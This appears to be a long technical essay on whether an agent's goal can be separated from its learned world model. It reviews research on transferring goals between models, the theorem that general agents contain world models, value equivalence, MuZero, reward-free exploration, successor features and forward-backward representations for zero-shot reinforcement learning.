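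In a car-racing game, Ricciardi and colleagues connected an encoder trained on a red background to a controller trained to drive slowly on a green one. The combination scored 83 without an affine map between them and 824 with one. Most other combinations with a map scored between 700 and 860, close to agents trained as a whole. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the mapped agents scored only between 8 and 52 under normal gravity, while agents trained as a whole scored 192 and 221. The researchers suspect that even a small error in the map can throw a landing off course and cause a crash. They also warn that an affine map may not be enough when tasks have drastically different rewards. People who think the objective shapes what is learned would expect problems in those cases.

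The component moved from one agent to the other was a controller, a set of trained reactions with a task built in. A planner could not take that task and find a new way to achieve it. The two encoders also differed mainly in the colours or camera angle they had learned from. Unlike the five-cell model, neither divided the world more finely than the other.

Researchers have moved *steering vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that make some behaviour more likely, from one language model to another. They find a vector by comparing the activity that two contrasting sets of prompts produce. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes a method for mapping such a vector from a small model into a larger one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors from the versions of Llama 3 with 1 billion and 3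 billion parameters also steer the version with 8 billion, in most cases with effects similar to the original's. This resembles passing a goal to a more capable successor, but the model only chooses between two options in these tests. They therefore measure a tendency to give certain answers, not whether the larger model would pursue a goal through many steps.

### A direct test

Researchers could specify a goal in one learned model, replace the model with a better one, and check whether the agent still achieves the goal. The world models of Maes and colleagues would be convenient to start with, because their goals are already embeddings, made from pictures of the desired result. Researchers could train a second, larger model from scratch, translate a goal's embedding into it, and have the planner use the translated embedding. For comparison, they could also encode the goal picture directly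 with the second model. If the translated goals worked about as well as the directly encoded ones across many tasks, that would be good evidence that goals can be carried over to a new model.

Translation matters most for goals that can't be specified with an image, such as a utility function trained on the first model's internal states. To test translation on these goals, researchers would need a simulator that records what really happened, so that they could measure success without relying on either model. They would also have to vary how much the planner searches, since more search would expose errors in the translation, as it does in any learned utility function.

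The second model would have to draw distinctions that the first one lacked, or the test would be too easy. But when the first model left a goal ambiguous, as with the second cell from the left, the researchers have no right answer to check against until the person who set the goal says which answer she wants. An agent could treat intermediate scores as a warning and ask her before it moves. For example, the middle cell's score of 0.503 shows that the old goal does not settle whether that cell counts.

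## What a model must contain to serve many goals

Replacing an agent's world model while keeping its goal tests how separate the two are, and so does giving one agent many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent cannot do well at enough multi-step goals without learning how its environment works. Someone could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices under different goals, without looking inside the agent.

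### Depth, failure rate and the error bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. The chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances stay the same over time. The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule for choosing actions that takes the goal as an input.

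A goal consists of steps such as "eventually reach the kitchen" or "turn on the dishwasher next", and it can allow alternative sequences of steps. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, which is three here.

The *failure rate* $d$ measures how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least $0.9\times0.8=0.72$.

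Let $p$ be the probability that some action in some state leads to some particular next state. If the agent's failure rate is at most $d$ for every goal up to depth $n$, its choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

For $p=0.5$ and $d=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.05 at depth 201. Greater depth can make up for a poor success rate, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate has the same bound of 0.05 if it keeps that rate on goals of depth 1,801.

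The bound is less informative for rare events. If $p$ is 0.01, the error at depth 201 can be slightly larger than 0.01, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. A model that serves many goals fairly well can therefore omit unlikely outcomes, and a new goal could depend on one of them.

### Reading probabilities from bets

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the agent at the fork can return after each trip, and that going left leads to a red light with probability 0.8. Its goal is to make ten trips to the left and either see at most $k$ red lights or see more than $k$. Its first action has to show which of the two it is trying for, so the choice amounts to a bet:

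| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ red | Chance of more than $k$ red | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 8 |

A perfect agent changes its bet at 8, which gives an estimate of 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could still bet on "more than 8", because that bet's 0.38 chance of winning is more than half the other bet's 0.62. It might not change until 9, so its choices give an estimate of either 0.8 or 0.9. More trips make the estimate finer. Each trip adds two steps to the goal, so a depth of 51 allows 25 trips and a depth of 201 allows 100.

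This bears on Taylor's twin agents, whose choices under a single goal were not enough to separate their beliefs from their values. An engineer who can set the goals herself knows what each agent is trying to do, so she can attribute the remaining differences to what it believes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, one can recover that model from the same bets, even where the model is wrong about the world.

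### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent can perform perfectly even when its choices don't narrow down what a given probability could be.

To see a red light next, the agent at the fork needs to know only that left is at least as likely as right to lead to one. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.51 and 0.49. For ten-trip bets, the agent also has to know how often red appears.

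### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The researchers then offered them bets of increasing depth and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors, over ten agents for each amount of experience, included these:

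| Greatest depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Going beyond 50 helped little, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so $d$ was 1 and the theorem's bound was useless. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

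These agents planned with explicit world models, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that bets can reveal a model an agent already has. It doesn't test whether a network trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, if their failure rate is below 0.5. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing random choices raises the bound on the error from about 0.05 to about 0.08 for $p=0.5$, $d=0.1$ and 100 trials.

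Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. At the fork, an agent could choose between trying to see seven red lights in a row and trying to see one blue light. The first has probability $0.8^7\approx0.21$ and the second 0.2, so a perfect agent tries for the seven reds. It would prefer one blue light to eight reds in a row, which have a probability of 0.17. From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of red is between 0.797 and 0.812.

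More surprisingly, the result extends to agents that cannot see which state they are in. The goals have no deadline, so even a blind robot can wander at random until it has made the required number of trials. It only has to bet correctly at the start, which requires knowing the odds. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the goals had to be achieved quickly.

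The extension depends on goals that refer to the real states. If a blind robot's goals referred only to its observations, and every state looked the same, it could achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the states. AIXI's goals also refer only to what it perceives, since its reward is part of its percept. Even an AIXI that could pursue every goal about its percepts would need to predict only percepts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its model would contain floors or diamonds.

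### What competence at many goals implies

The theorem is good evidence for part of *interchange*, the claim that one unchanged model serves every goal. An agent that handles enough multi-step goals has to know the probabilities that all of them depend on. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of these probabilities could in principle support good policies for any well-defined objective, including ones the agent never trained on. How far this happens in practice depends on whether the agent can also plan for those objectives.

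The theorem doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the agent. A vast table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy it. An observer could calculate the probabilities from the table, although no entry states one. In a neural network, the same parameters may predict the world and choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a single joint distribution over actions and future observations, which serves as a policy when used to generate the next action and as a world model when used to predict what follows an action. An engineer who changed a network's shared parameters to give it a new goal could easily change its predictions too.

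She could instead leave the agent unchanged, recover the probabilities through bets, and give them to a separate planner with the new goal. Building this second system would avoid the problem of *retrofit*, which is changing a trained system's goal and nothing else. But even the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to estimate, and Richens and colleagues leave larger-scale procedures to future research.

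She also could not add a goal that refers to something outside the recovered states, such as the warmer bulb at the fork, because the theorem takes the list of states as given.

A model that serves every goal in one environment may also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. If someone disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals.

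### A model trained for one reward

An agent with a single goal can use a model that contains much less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should build its model for the planning it will do, instead of trying to predict everything.

Their definition uses a *value function* $v$, which gives each state a number, typically the total reward the agent can expect from there on. To plan, the agent repeatedly updates these numbers. For a policy $\pi$, the updated value of state $s$ is

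$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on the future. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. They may disagree about everything else.

Suppose the lights at the fork can also be green, and the agent's goal scores red and green at 1 and blue at 0. The smaller model below has learned the paths for this goal and treats green as if it were red:

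| | Red | Green | Blue | Score for "red or green" | Score for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in reality | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Left, in the smaller model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, in both | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The smaller model is perfect for the original goal, and the agent correctly goes left. If an engineer changes the goal to "red", the agent still goes left, where it will see red half as often as on the right. Better planning would not help, because the error is in the model.

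Adding goals removes this freedom. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, a full model has 1,900 free parameters, 19 for each of the 100 state-action pairs. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the model must give correct updates for ten independent value functions and every action, at most 1,000 free parameters remain. With twenty, none remain, so only the true model meets the requirement. This agrees with the theorem about general agents, although it concerns what a model must satisfy in training rather than what an observer can infer from behaviour.

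A model can serve some additional goals without containing anything more. If it gives correct updates for two value functions, it also gives correct updates for every weighted sum of them. LeCun's cleaning robot, with its reweighted costs, is a similar case.

Even a single goal can require a lot of the model. When an agent plans many steps ahead, each update produces a new value function, and the model has to be accurate for that function too. Training for one difficult goal in a rich environment might therefore come close to determining the whole model, as Silver and colleagues' view of the squirrel would suggest. This isn't guaranteed, because the model may still merge two features that always affect the reward in the same way.

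Designers have a good reason to accept this loss. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict the next state, on tasks that involved navigating four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had to be small. So a designer who wants the best performance on one goal may have to choose a model that is worse for others.

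### MuZero's model

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known example of this kind of training. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searches future moves using the true rules of the game, while MuZero learns its own model. The model turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how each possible action would change it.

Training compares MuZero's predictions of rewards, values and likely moves with what later play and search produce. The predicted transitions have no training target of their own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. MuZero's list of numbers need not be enough to reconstruct the next screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates this training to a version of value equivalence in which the model must give the correct long-run value of each policy.

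*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such models can evaluate policies. The researchers trained 30 agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a lunar lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they ran a policy's actions through both MuZero's model and the real environment, and compared the total rewards. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate the more a policy differed from those that had collected its training data.

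MuZero performs well anyway, partly because its search favours moves to which its learned policy already gives high probability. Jinke He and colleagues find that the model is more accurate for those moves. They suspect that the model helps less by finding new plans than by helping the network represent values and policies. This would make the model harder to reuse, since a new goal will often require moves to which the old policy gave low probability.

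These tests changed the policy but kept the reward the same. The model could perform worse with a new reward. In Breakout, the position of the paddle affects the future score, so MuZero's list of numbers probably represents it, and an engineer might be able to train a new output for a goal about the paddle. But nothing in MuZero's training requires the list to represent a decoration on the screen that never affects the score, so a goal about the decoration might require a new model.

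### The price of learning before the goal is known

A designer who wants a model that serves many goals can have the agent explore before she chooses a goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides learning into two phases. In the first, the agent explores without rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and must find a good policy without further experience.

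*Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) defines success as having a policy that, with high probability, earns a total reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for whichever reward function the agent receives. Halving $\varepsilon$ usually requires four times as much experience.

For an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, explored in episodes of $H$ steps, the 2020 algorithm needs about

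$$\frac{S^2A\cdot\text{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $\text{poly}(H)$ is some power of $H$. The same episodes then serve any number of reward functions. For one reward known from the start, the best algorithms need a number that grows with $SA$ instead of $S^2A$. With 20 states and 5 actions, $S^2A$ is 2,000 and $SA$ is 100. The general model therefore costs about 20 times as much in this respect, and the ratio grows with the number of states. The powers of $H$ and the constants also differ, so this is not a prediction of the actual numbers of episodes.

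Value equivalence helps explain the difference. The agent needs only one average for each of the 100 pairs of state and action to plan for a single value function, but it needs the 19 free probabilities used to compute each average to plan for any value function.

The agent may need the extra episodes because it must prepare for every goal, not just because it explores without a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether about $SA$ episodes would be enough if the designer fixed one reward in advance and hid it during exploration. The paper's lower bound doesn't answer this question because it applies to agents that must handle all possible rewards.

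Knowing something about the environment's structure can reduce the number of episodes needed. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) studies environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of $m$ components. The agent has to learn the weights, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. One of its algorithms needs about $H^5m^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when the probabilities don't change within an episode, and any algorithm needs at least about $H^2m/\varepsilon^2$. With ten components and episodes of ten steps, these differ by a factor of 10,000, so the number of episodes actually required is still quite uncertain. Successor features and forward-backward representations also prepare for new rewards by learning reusable predictions in advance.

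### AIXI's exploration

AIXI doesn't have a phase of exploration without reward. What it explores depends on its goal, so its model can be poor for other goals, as with the untried path at the fork.

However, broader exploration reduces the reward an agent collects. If an agent that wants red lights makes ten trips to the left, it sees eight on average. If it makes five trips each way, it sees an average of only 5.5, but it learns about both paths. An agent that already knows left is better for red has no reason to give up 2.5 red lights for that knowledge unless it thinks the rewards might later change. AIXI could in principle explore to prepare for such a change, but only if its mixture gave the change enough weight.

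A designer could first let a knowledge-seeking agent explore, then give the model it learns to a planner with an ordinary goal. The training period of Hibbard's agent and the reward-free recordings of Maes and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

These methods work best when the explorer can recover from its mistakes. Reward-free exploration lets it recover by starting a new episode every $H$ steps, and the theorem about general agents assumes that the agent can always return to any state. AIXI, however, has only one lifetime. In Hutter's pair of worlds, the explorer would have to make the irreversible choice before it received the goal meant to guide that choice.

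## How well trained agents take on new reward functions without retraining

An agent that receives its goal only after exploring can search its world model for a good plan, which may take a long time for each new goal, or it can do most of the computation in advance by learning how to act for many goals. Researchers call it *zero-shot transfer* when an agent acts well for a new reward function without further training on it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that also rules out planning after the goal arrives, since a planner can produce behaviour that the agent never learned. Experiments under either definition test *interchange* quite directly, because the trained system stays fixed and only the reward changes.

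### Successor features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) starts with rewards that are weighted sums of features. For a garden robot, the features might be the numbers of apples it picks and pots it waters. If $\phi$ lists the features of one step and $w$ their weights, the reward for that step is $\phi^\top w$.

For each policy $\pi$ that it has learned, the agent stores its *successor features*, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. These are the total amounts of each feature that it expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. The value of the policy under any weights is then

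$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The agent can calculate how well an old policy would do for a new goal just by multiplying, using the new goal's reward weights. If it doesn't have the weights, it can estimate them from examples of rewards.

Suppose the garden robot has two policies. It expects 8 apples and 1 watered pot from the first, and 2 apples and 6 watered pots from the second. Four goals give these values:

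| Weights (apples, pots) | Policy (8, 1) | Policy (2, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 2 | first |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 6 | second |
| (1, 1) | 9 | 8 | first |
| (−1, 0) | −8 | −2 | second |

Under the last goal, the robot should leave the apples on the trees. The second policy is the better of the two it has stored, but standing still would be better than either, with a score of 0. The robot's predictions are correct for all four goals, but it can choose only between its stored policies, and neither one stands still.

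Barreto and colleagues improve on this by having the agent compare again at every step. In each state, it considers taking each action and then following each stored policy, and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the robot has just picked its eighth apple. If it would now water one pot under the first policy and five under the second, it switches to the second and ends with 13, more than either policy would have scored alone.

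They prove that an agent that does this will perform at least as well as the best stored policy if the stored values are exact. For the goal (−1, 0), that guarantees only −2. If the stored values can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon$, the guarantee falls by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it falls by 20, which is more than any difference in the table.

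The method suits goals that reweight familiar things, such as an animal's changing hunger and thirst or a factory's changing prices, both examples from Barreto and colleagues. It can't make the garden robot work quietly unless noise is one of the features. LeCun's reweighted costs have the same limit.

### How people respond to changed rewards

Successor features predict where a policy leads without recording what each action does along the way, so they are not a world model in the usual sense. If someone locks a garden gate, a world model needs one new prediction, but with successor features, every stored total that depended on the gate being open is wrong until the agent relearns it.

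*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad et al., 2017) used this difference to study human planning. People first learned two chains of states, each with a different starting state and a different reward at the end. They then saw only the later parts of the chains. For some people, the two rewards had swapped places, while for others the rewards stayed in place but each middle state now led to the other chain's end. Both changes reversed which starting state was better, and the researchers asked people which one they now preferred.

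Suppose start A leads to a red room worth 10, and start B leads to a blue room worth 1. Then either the rooms' rewards are swapped, or the transitions are swapped so that A leads to the blue room and B to the red one. A person who thinks through every step should handle both changes equally well. A person who has stored only that A ends in red and B ends in blue can handle swapped rewards, because she multiplies the same predictions by the new values and gets 1 for A and 10 for B. But if the transitions are swapped, she still believes that A ends in red, so she wrongly values it at 10.

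People adapted partly to changed transitions, but better to changed rewards. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored long-range predictions with step-by-step planning. So adapting easily to a new reward is not, on its own, good evidence that people consult a complete model of how each action works. The tasks had only a few states and the rewards were sums of money, so the results are little evidence of how people take on a wholly unfamiliar aim.

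### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose the features. *Forward-backward (FB) representations* are learned from experience instead, and are meant to cover every reward function on states. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) explains the method and compares it with ten ways of choosing features.

FB learns two functions from experience without rewards. The backward function $B(s')$ gives each state $s'$ a list of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ gives another list of $d$ numbers for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi_z$. There is a policy for every list $z$ of $d$ numbers. Training adjusts both functions until $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ approximates how often the agent will visit $s'$ in future, with later visits counting for less, relative to how common $s'$ is in the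 training data.

When a designer supplies a reward function $r$, the agent computes a task vector

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

which is an average over the states in the training data, $\rho$. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The task vector both selects a policy and provides the weights for evaluating it. If $F$ and $B$ predict future visits perfectly for every $z$, the chosen policy is optimal for any reward function at all.

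In a continuous world, a perfect fit requires infinitely long lists. With a finite $d$, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the components of $B$, because the averaging discards everything else about the reward. Suppose a corridor has four cells that are equally common in the data, and $B$ is (1, 0) for the two left cells and (0, 1) for the two right cells. A reward of 1 in only the first cell gives the task vector (0.25, 0), and so does a reward of 1 in only the second, so the agent behaves the same way for both goals. A user can direct it to the left half of the corridor but not to a particular cell there.

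A short list of features can still cover many goals if it contains the right ones. Touati and colleagues consider a ring of places where the agent can step left or right. Two features, the cosine and sine of the agent's angle, are enough to send it to any place on the ring, even if there are thousands. With the right weights, these features give a reward that is highest at the target and falls off on both sides, so the agent can get there by stepping toward higher reward.

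By contrast, a complete description of the state can be useless for specifying rewards. In a maze, the coordinates $x$ and $y$ give the agent's exact position. But a reward of the form $ax+by$ always grows in some direction, so it can't be highest at a spot in the middle. Touati and colleagues give this as the reason that features from methods such as state reconstruction failed in their maze. Interchanging goals therefore depends on both what a system represents and whether its goal slot can use the form of that representation.

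### Results in simulation

Touati and colleagues tested the methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. In one, a maze, the agent had to reach various points. In the others, it had to make a two-legged walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot perform movements such as running, jumping or flipping over. The agents learned from recordings that three exploration programs had made without task rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard algorithm, TD3, separately for each task, using the same recordings and that task's rewards.

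On average, FB reached 81% of the score TD3 reached when trained on the same data, and 85% with the recordings that suited it best. The best method based on successor features reached 74%. TD3 sometimes learned little from the data, so a high percentage can still be a low score. FB took on new tasks without retraining, but except in the maze, it needed 10,000 examples of states with their rewards to identify each one. None of the environments involved chance.

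Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues ran a harder test in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025). They trained an FB agent to control a simulated human body with 69 control inputs. The agent practised for 30 million steps without task rewards. They also trained its policies to resemble the movements in about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people.

They then tested it with 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 recorded motions to follow that it had not seen in training. The table compares it with agents trained separately for each goal, and with a later version that was more than ten times as large:

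| | Trained for each goal | General agent | Larger general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total reward | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New motions followed | 94% | 83% | 84% |

Averaged task by task, the first general agent earned 61% of the specialists' reward and the larger one earned 72%. These figures may slightly exaggerate the gap, because the specialists' scores on the reward and pose tasks are the best of five runs, while the first general agent's are averages. Following motions went best, as one would expect of an agent trained to move like the people in the recordings.

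The scores also don't measure how natural the movement looks. Fifty people watched clips of the first general agent and the specialists, and judged that both solved the reward tasks about equally often. They found the general agent more human-like in 83% of the comparisons and the specialist more human-like in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, so the specialist used whatever movement scored best, while the general agent moved somewhat like a person.

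The recordings therefore supplied part of the goal. This helps when the designer wants ordinary human movement but forgets to specify it, but it is a disadvantage when she wants something else. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent struggles with tasks far from the recordings, such as moving on the ground. The agent also senses only its own body, so no reward function could make it find its way around a room or handle objects.

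*BFM-Zero* (2025) builds on the same method, again combining simulator practice with recorded human behaviour. It lets a user prompt a humanoid with either a motion to follow or a reward to maximise.

### Poor data and misleading values

Recordings of real systems tend to be smaller and less varied than those in these benchmarks. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that FB can fail on such data because it overestimates the value of actions missing from it. In a simple maze, FB predicted *higher* values when it had fewer and poorer recordings, even though the resulting policies performed badly.

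In one demonstration, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the maze recordings and tested whether the agent could reach two targets. Both were still reachable using the remaining movements. Standard FB reached neither because it overvalued the missing movements. A more conservative version, which lowers the value of actions missing from the data, reached both.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, find a related fault in FB's predictions of how often states will be visited. On two walking tasks, many of the predictions were negative, which is impossible for a number of visits, and others were enormous. A penalty like Jeen's only partly corrected this. Their method keeps both the estimated values and the policy close to actions in the recordings. It also uses more expressive networks, since simply enlarging the original ones did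 not help. They report that it performed best or nearly best on their benchmarks.

Instead of staying close to the recordings, an agent can collect better ones, although the bounds on reward-free exploration suggest that preparing for every goal takes a lot of data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses FB to decide what to explore. The method trains several copies of the forward function, finds a policy whose value the copies disagree about, and has the agent follow it. In simulations, FB learned good policies from less data this way than with other exploration methods.

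Faulty sensors can make an FB agent pursue the wrong goal even when the designer's reward function is correct, because FB uses its learned representation of states to interpret the goal as well as to predict. Jeen added noise to the observations of the simulated walker. The agent mistook the state it was in when the noisy observations went into the forward function and the policy, and it mistook the task when they went into the backward function, which computes the task vector.

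### Which goals the agent practises

FB and similar methods train without the rewards that the designer will later supply. Instead, they generate task vectors, which serve as practice goals, and learn a policy for each. They usually choose the vectors at random, so that all directions are equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that most of these practice goals teach the agent very little.

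An agent learns from a practice goal only if some policies score better on it than others. Bendib and colleagues measure this by the variance of the scores across policies. For random task vectors of length 1, its average is

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much the agent's possible behaviours vary in each independent direction. A body can only do so much, so the sum stays limited as $d$ grows. If it is 10, the average variance is 2 with five features but only 0.2 with fifty. Most random goals in the larger space reward combinations of features that the agent can hardly affect, so everything it does looks about equally good, and noise in training can hide the small differences that remain.

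A larger $d$ discards less of the designer's reward but makes practice on random goals less informative. Bendib and colleagues instead take their practice goals from the data. They cut the recordings into stretches, add up the features in each stretch with later steps counting for less, and scale the result to length 1 to get a task vector. Each practice goal then rewards something like what an agent did in the recordings. This raised zero-shot performance by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

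Bendib and colleagues note that benchmark tasks are usually plausible movements, such as walking, jumping and flipping, that resemble behaviour in the recordings. The improvement may be smaller for goals that nobody has come close to achieving. The same concern applies to methods that train a network to take an encoded reward function as input. Di Ventura and colleagues describe one trained on goal-reaching rewards, weighted sums of features and the outputs of random networks, and note that such methods depend on how well the training rewards cover later ones.

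The agent trained without any final goal, but the choice of practice goals still changed how well it pursued new ones. This gives some support to the view that the objective shapes what is learned.

### Planning with a model after the goal arrives

A planner doesn't need a stored policy for the new goal. Given weights of (−1, 0) and an accurate model, the garden robot would soon find that it should stand still. Planning should therefore work better for unusual goals, if the model is accurate enough.

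Tirinzoni and colleagues compared the two approaches on the simulated humanoid. They used a planner called MPPI, which tries out many variations on a sequence of actions in a model and favours those that score well. With the true simulator as its model, MPPI had an average reward of 178.5, about 18% more than the first general agent but well below the specialists. With a learned model, it did so poorly on every task that they left it out of their main results. Diffuser, a planner that generates whole sequences of actions with a learned model, scored 85.3.

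The contrast between the two versions of MPPI suggests that the learned model was the main weakness. Tirinzoni and colleagues don't say whether its predictions were poor everywhere or whether the planner favored plans that the model overrated. Random errors are enough to cause the second problem. If 1,000 plans would all really score 5, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best will have a predicted score of about 8.2 but a real score of 5. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how far chosen plans and random plans fall short of their predicted scores. A much larger shortfall for the chosen plans would mean the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

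Like a planner, a forward-backward (FB) policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it can also pick one that looks best only because the estimate is wrong. Zheng and colleagues trace FB's errors partly to such actions. FB makes these choices during training, whereas a planner makes them again for each goal.

Even with a perfect model, a planner can perform poorly if its goal is badly specified. Using the true simulator, MPPI reached 73% of the target poses, compared with 48% for the first general agent, but MPPI was further from the targets on average. The researchers think this is because MPPI's goal scored only the body's position, not its speed, so it reached poses but failed to hold them.

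Planning also took much longer. MPPI needed at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement, and Diffuser about five hours. The general agent needed 12 seconds, including the time to work out the task vector.

Planning has worked better for some simpler robot tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict the effects of actions. As in the later and much smaller system of Maes and colleagues, the user sets a goal with a picture. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when robot arms picked up and placed new objects in unfamiliar surroundings. But the user also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, and so did part of the planning.

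### Goals that are not sums of rewards

FB covers rewards that depend on the current state, but some goals can't be expressed as such rewards. Suppose a guard can check one of two doors each night and wants to choose at random, with equal chances, so that nobody can predict where she will be. If one door brings more reward, the best policy is to check that door every night. If both bring the same reward, every policy is equally good, so the reward gives her no reason to choose at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) uses an abstract version of this case to prove that FB can fit its training objective perfectly and still have no policy that achieves the goal.

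Bagatella and colleagues' method, Soft FB, adds a bonus for varied actions during training. If the left of two doors has a slightly higher reward, the agent then checks it more often than the right door, but not every time. They prove that, with perfect training, Soft FB produces a nearly optimal policy for any goal that is a differentiable function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

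This even covers a robot that should leave a lamp on in exactly one of two rooms, a goal that no reward without memory can express. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the robot leaves the lamps on in the first and second rooms, respectively. The designer can have the robot maximise $(p_1-p_2)^2$, which is 1 for the two acceptable plans and 0 if it always leaves both lamps on or both off.

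The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists among those the agent has learned. There is no formula for that policy's task vector, so the agent has to search for it, using its predictions of future visits to score each candidate. Di Ventura and colleagues observe that it is unclear how much a method can search and still count as zero-shot. The search also relies on the agent's predictions, which Zheng and colleagues found can be badly wrong in standard FB.

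### An experiment with unfamiliar goals

So far, agents adapt best to goals that reweight features they have already learned and call for behaviour like that in their data. Even on many of these goals, general agents perform well below specialists. The dispute over whether goals can be swapped freely is about why this gap exists. A larger representation might close it, or training might leave out things that only unfamiliar goals require.

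The larger humanoid agent earned an average of 72% of the specialists' reward, up from 61%, which slightly supports the first explanation. But the researchers changed the network's design as well as its size, and the averages don't separate familiar goals from unfamiliar ones.

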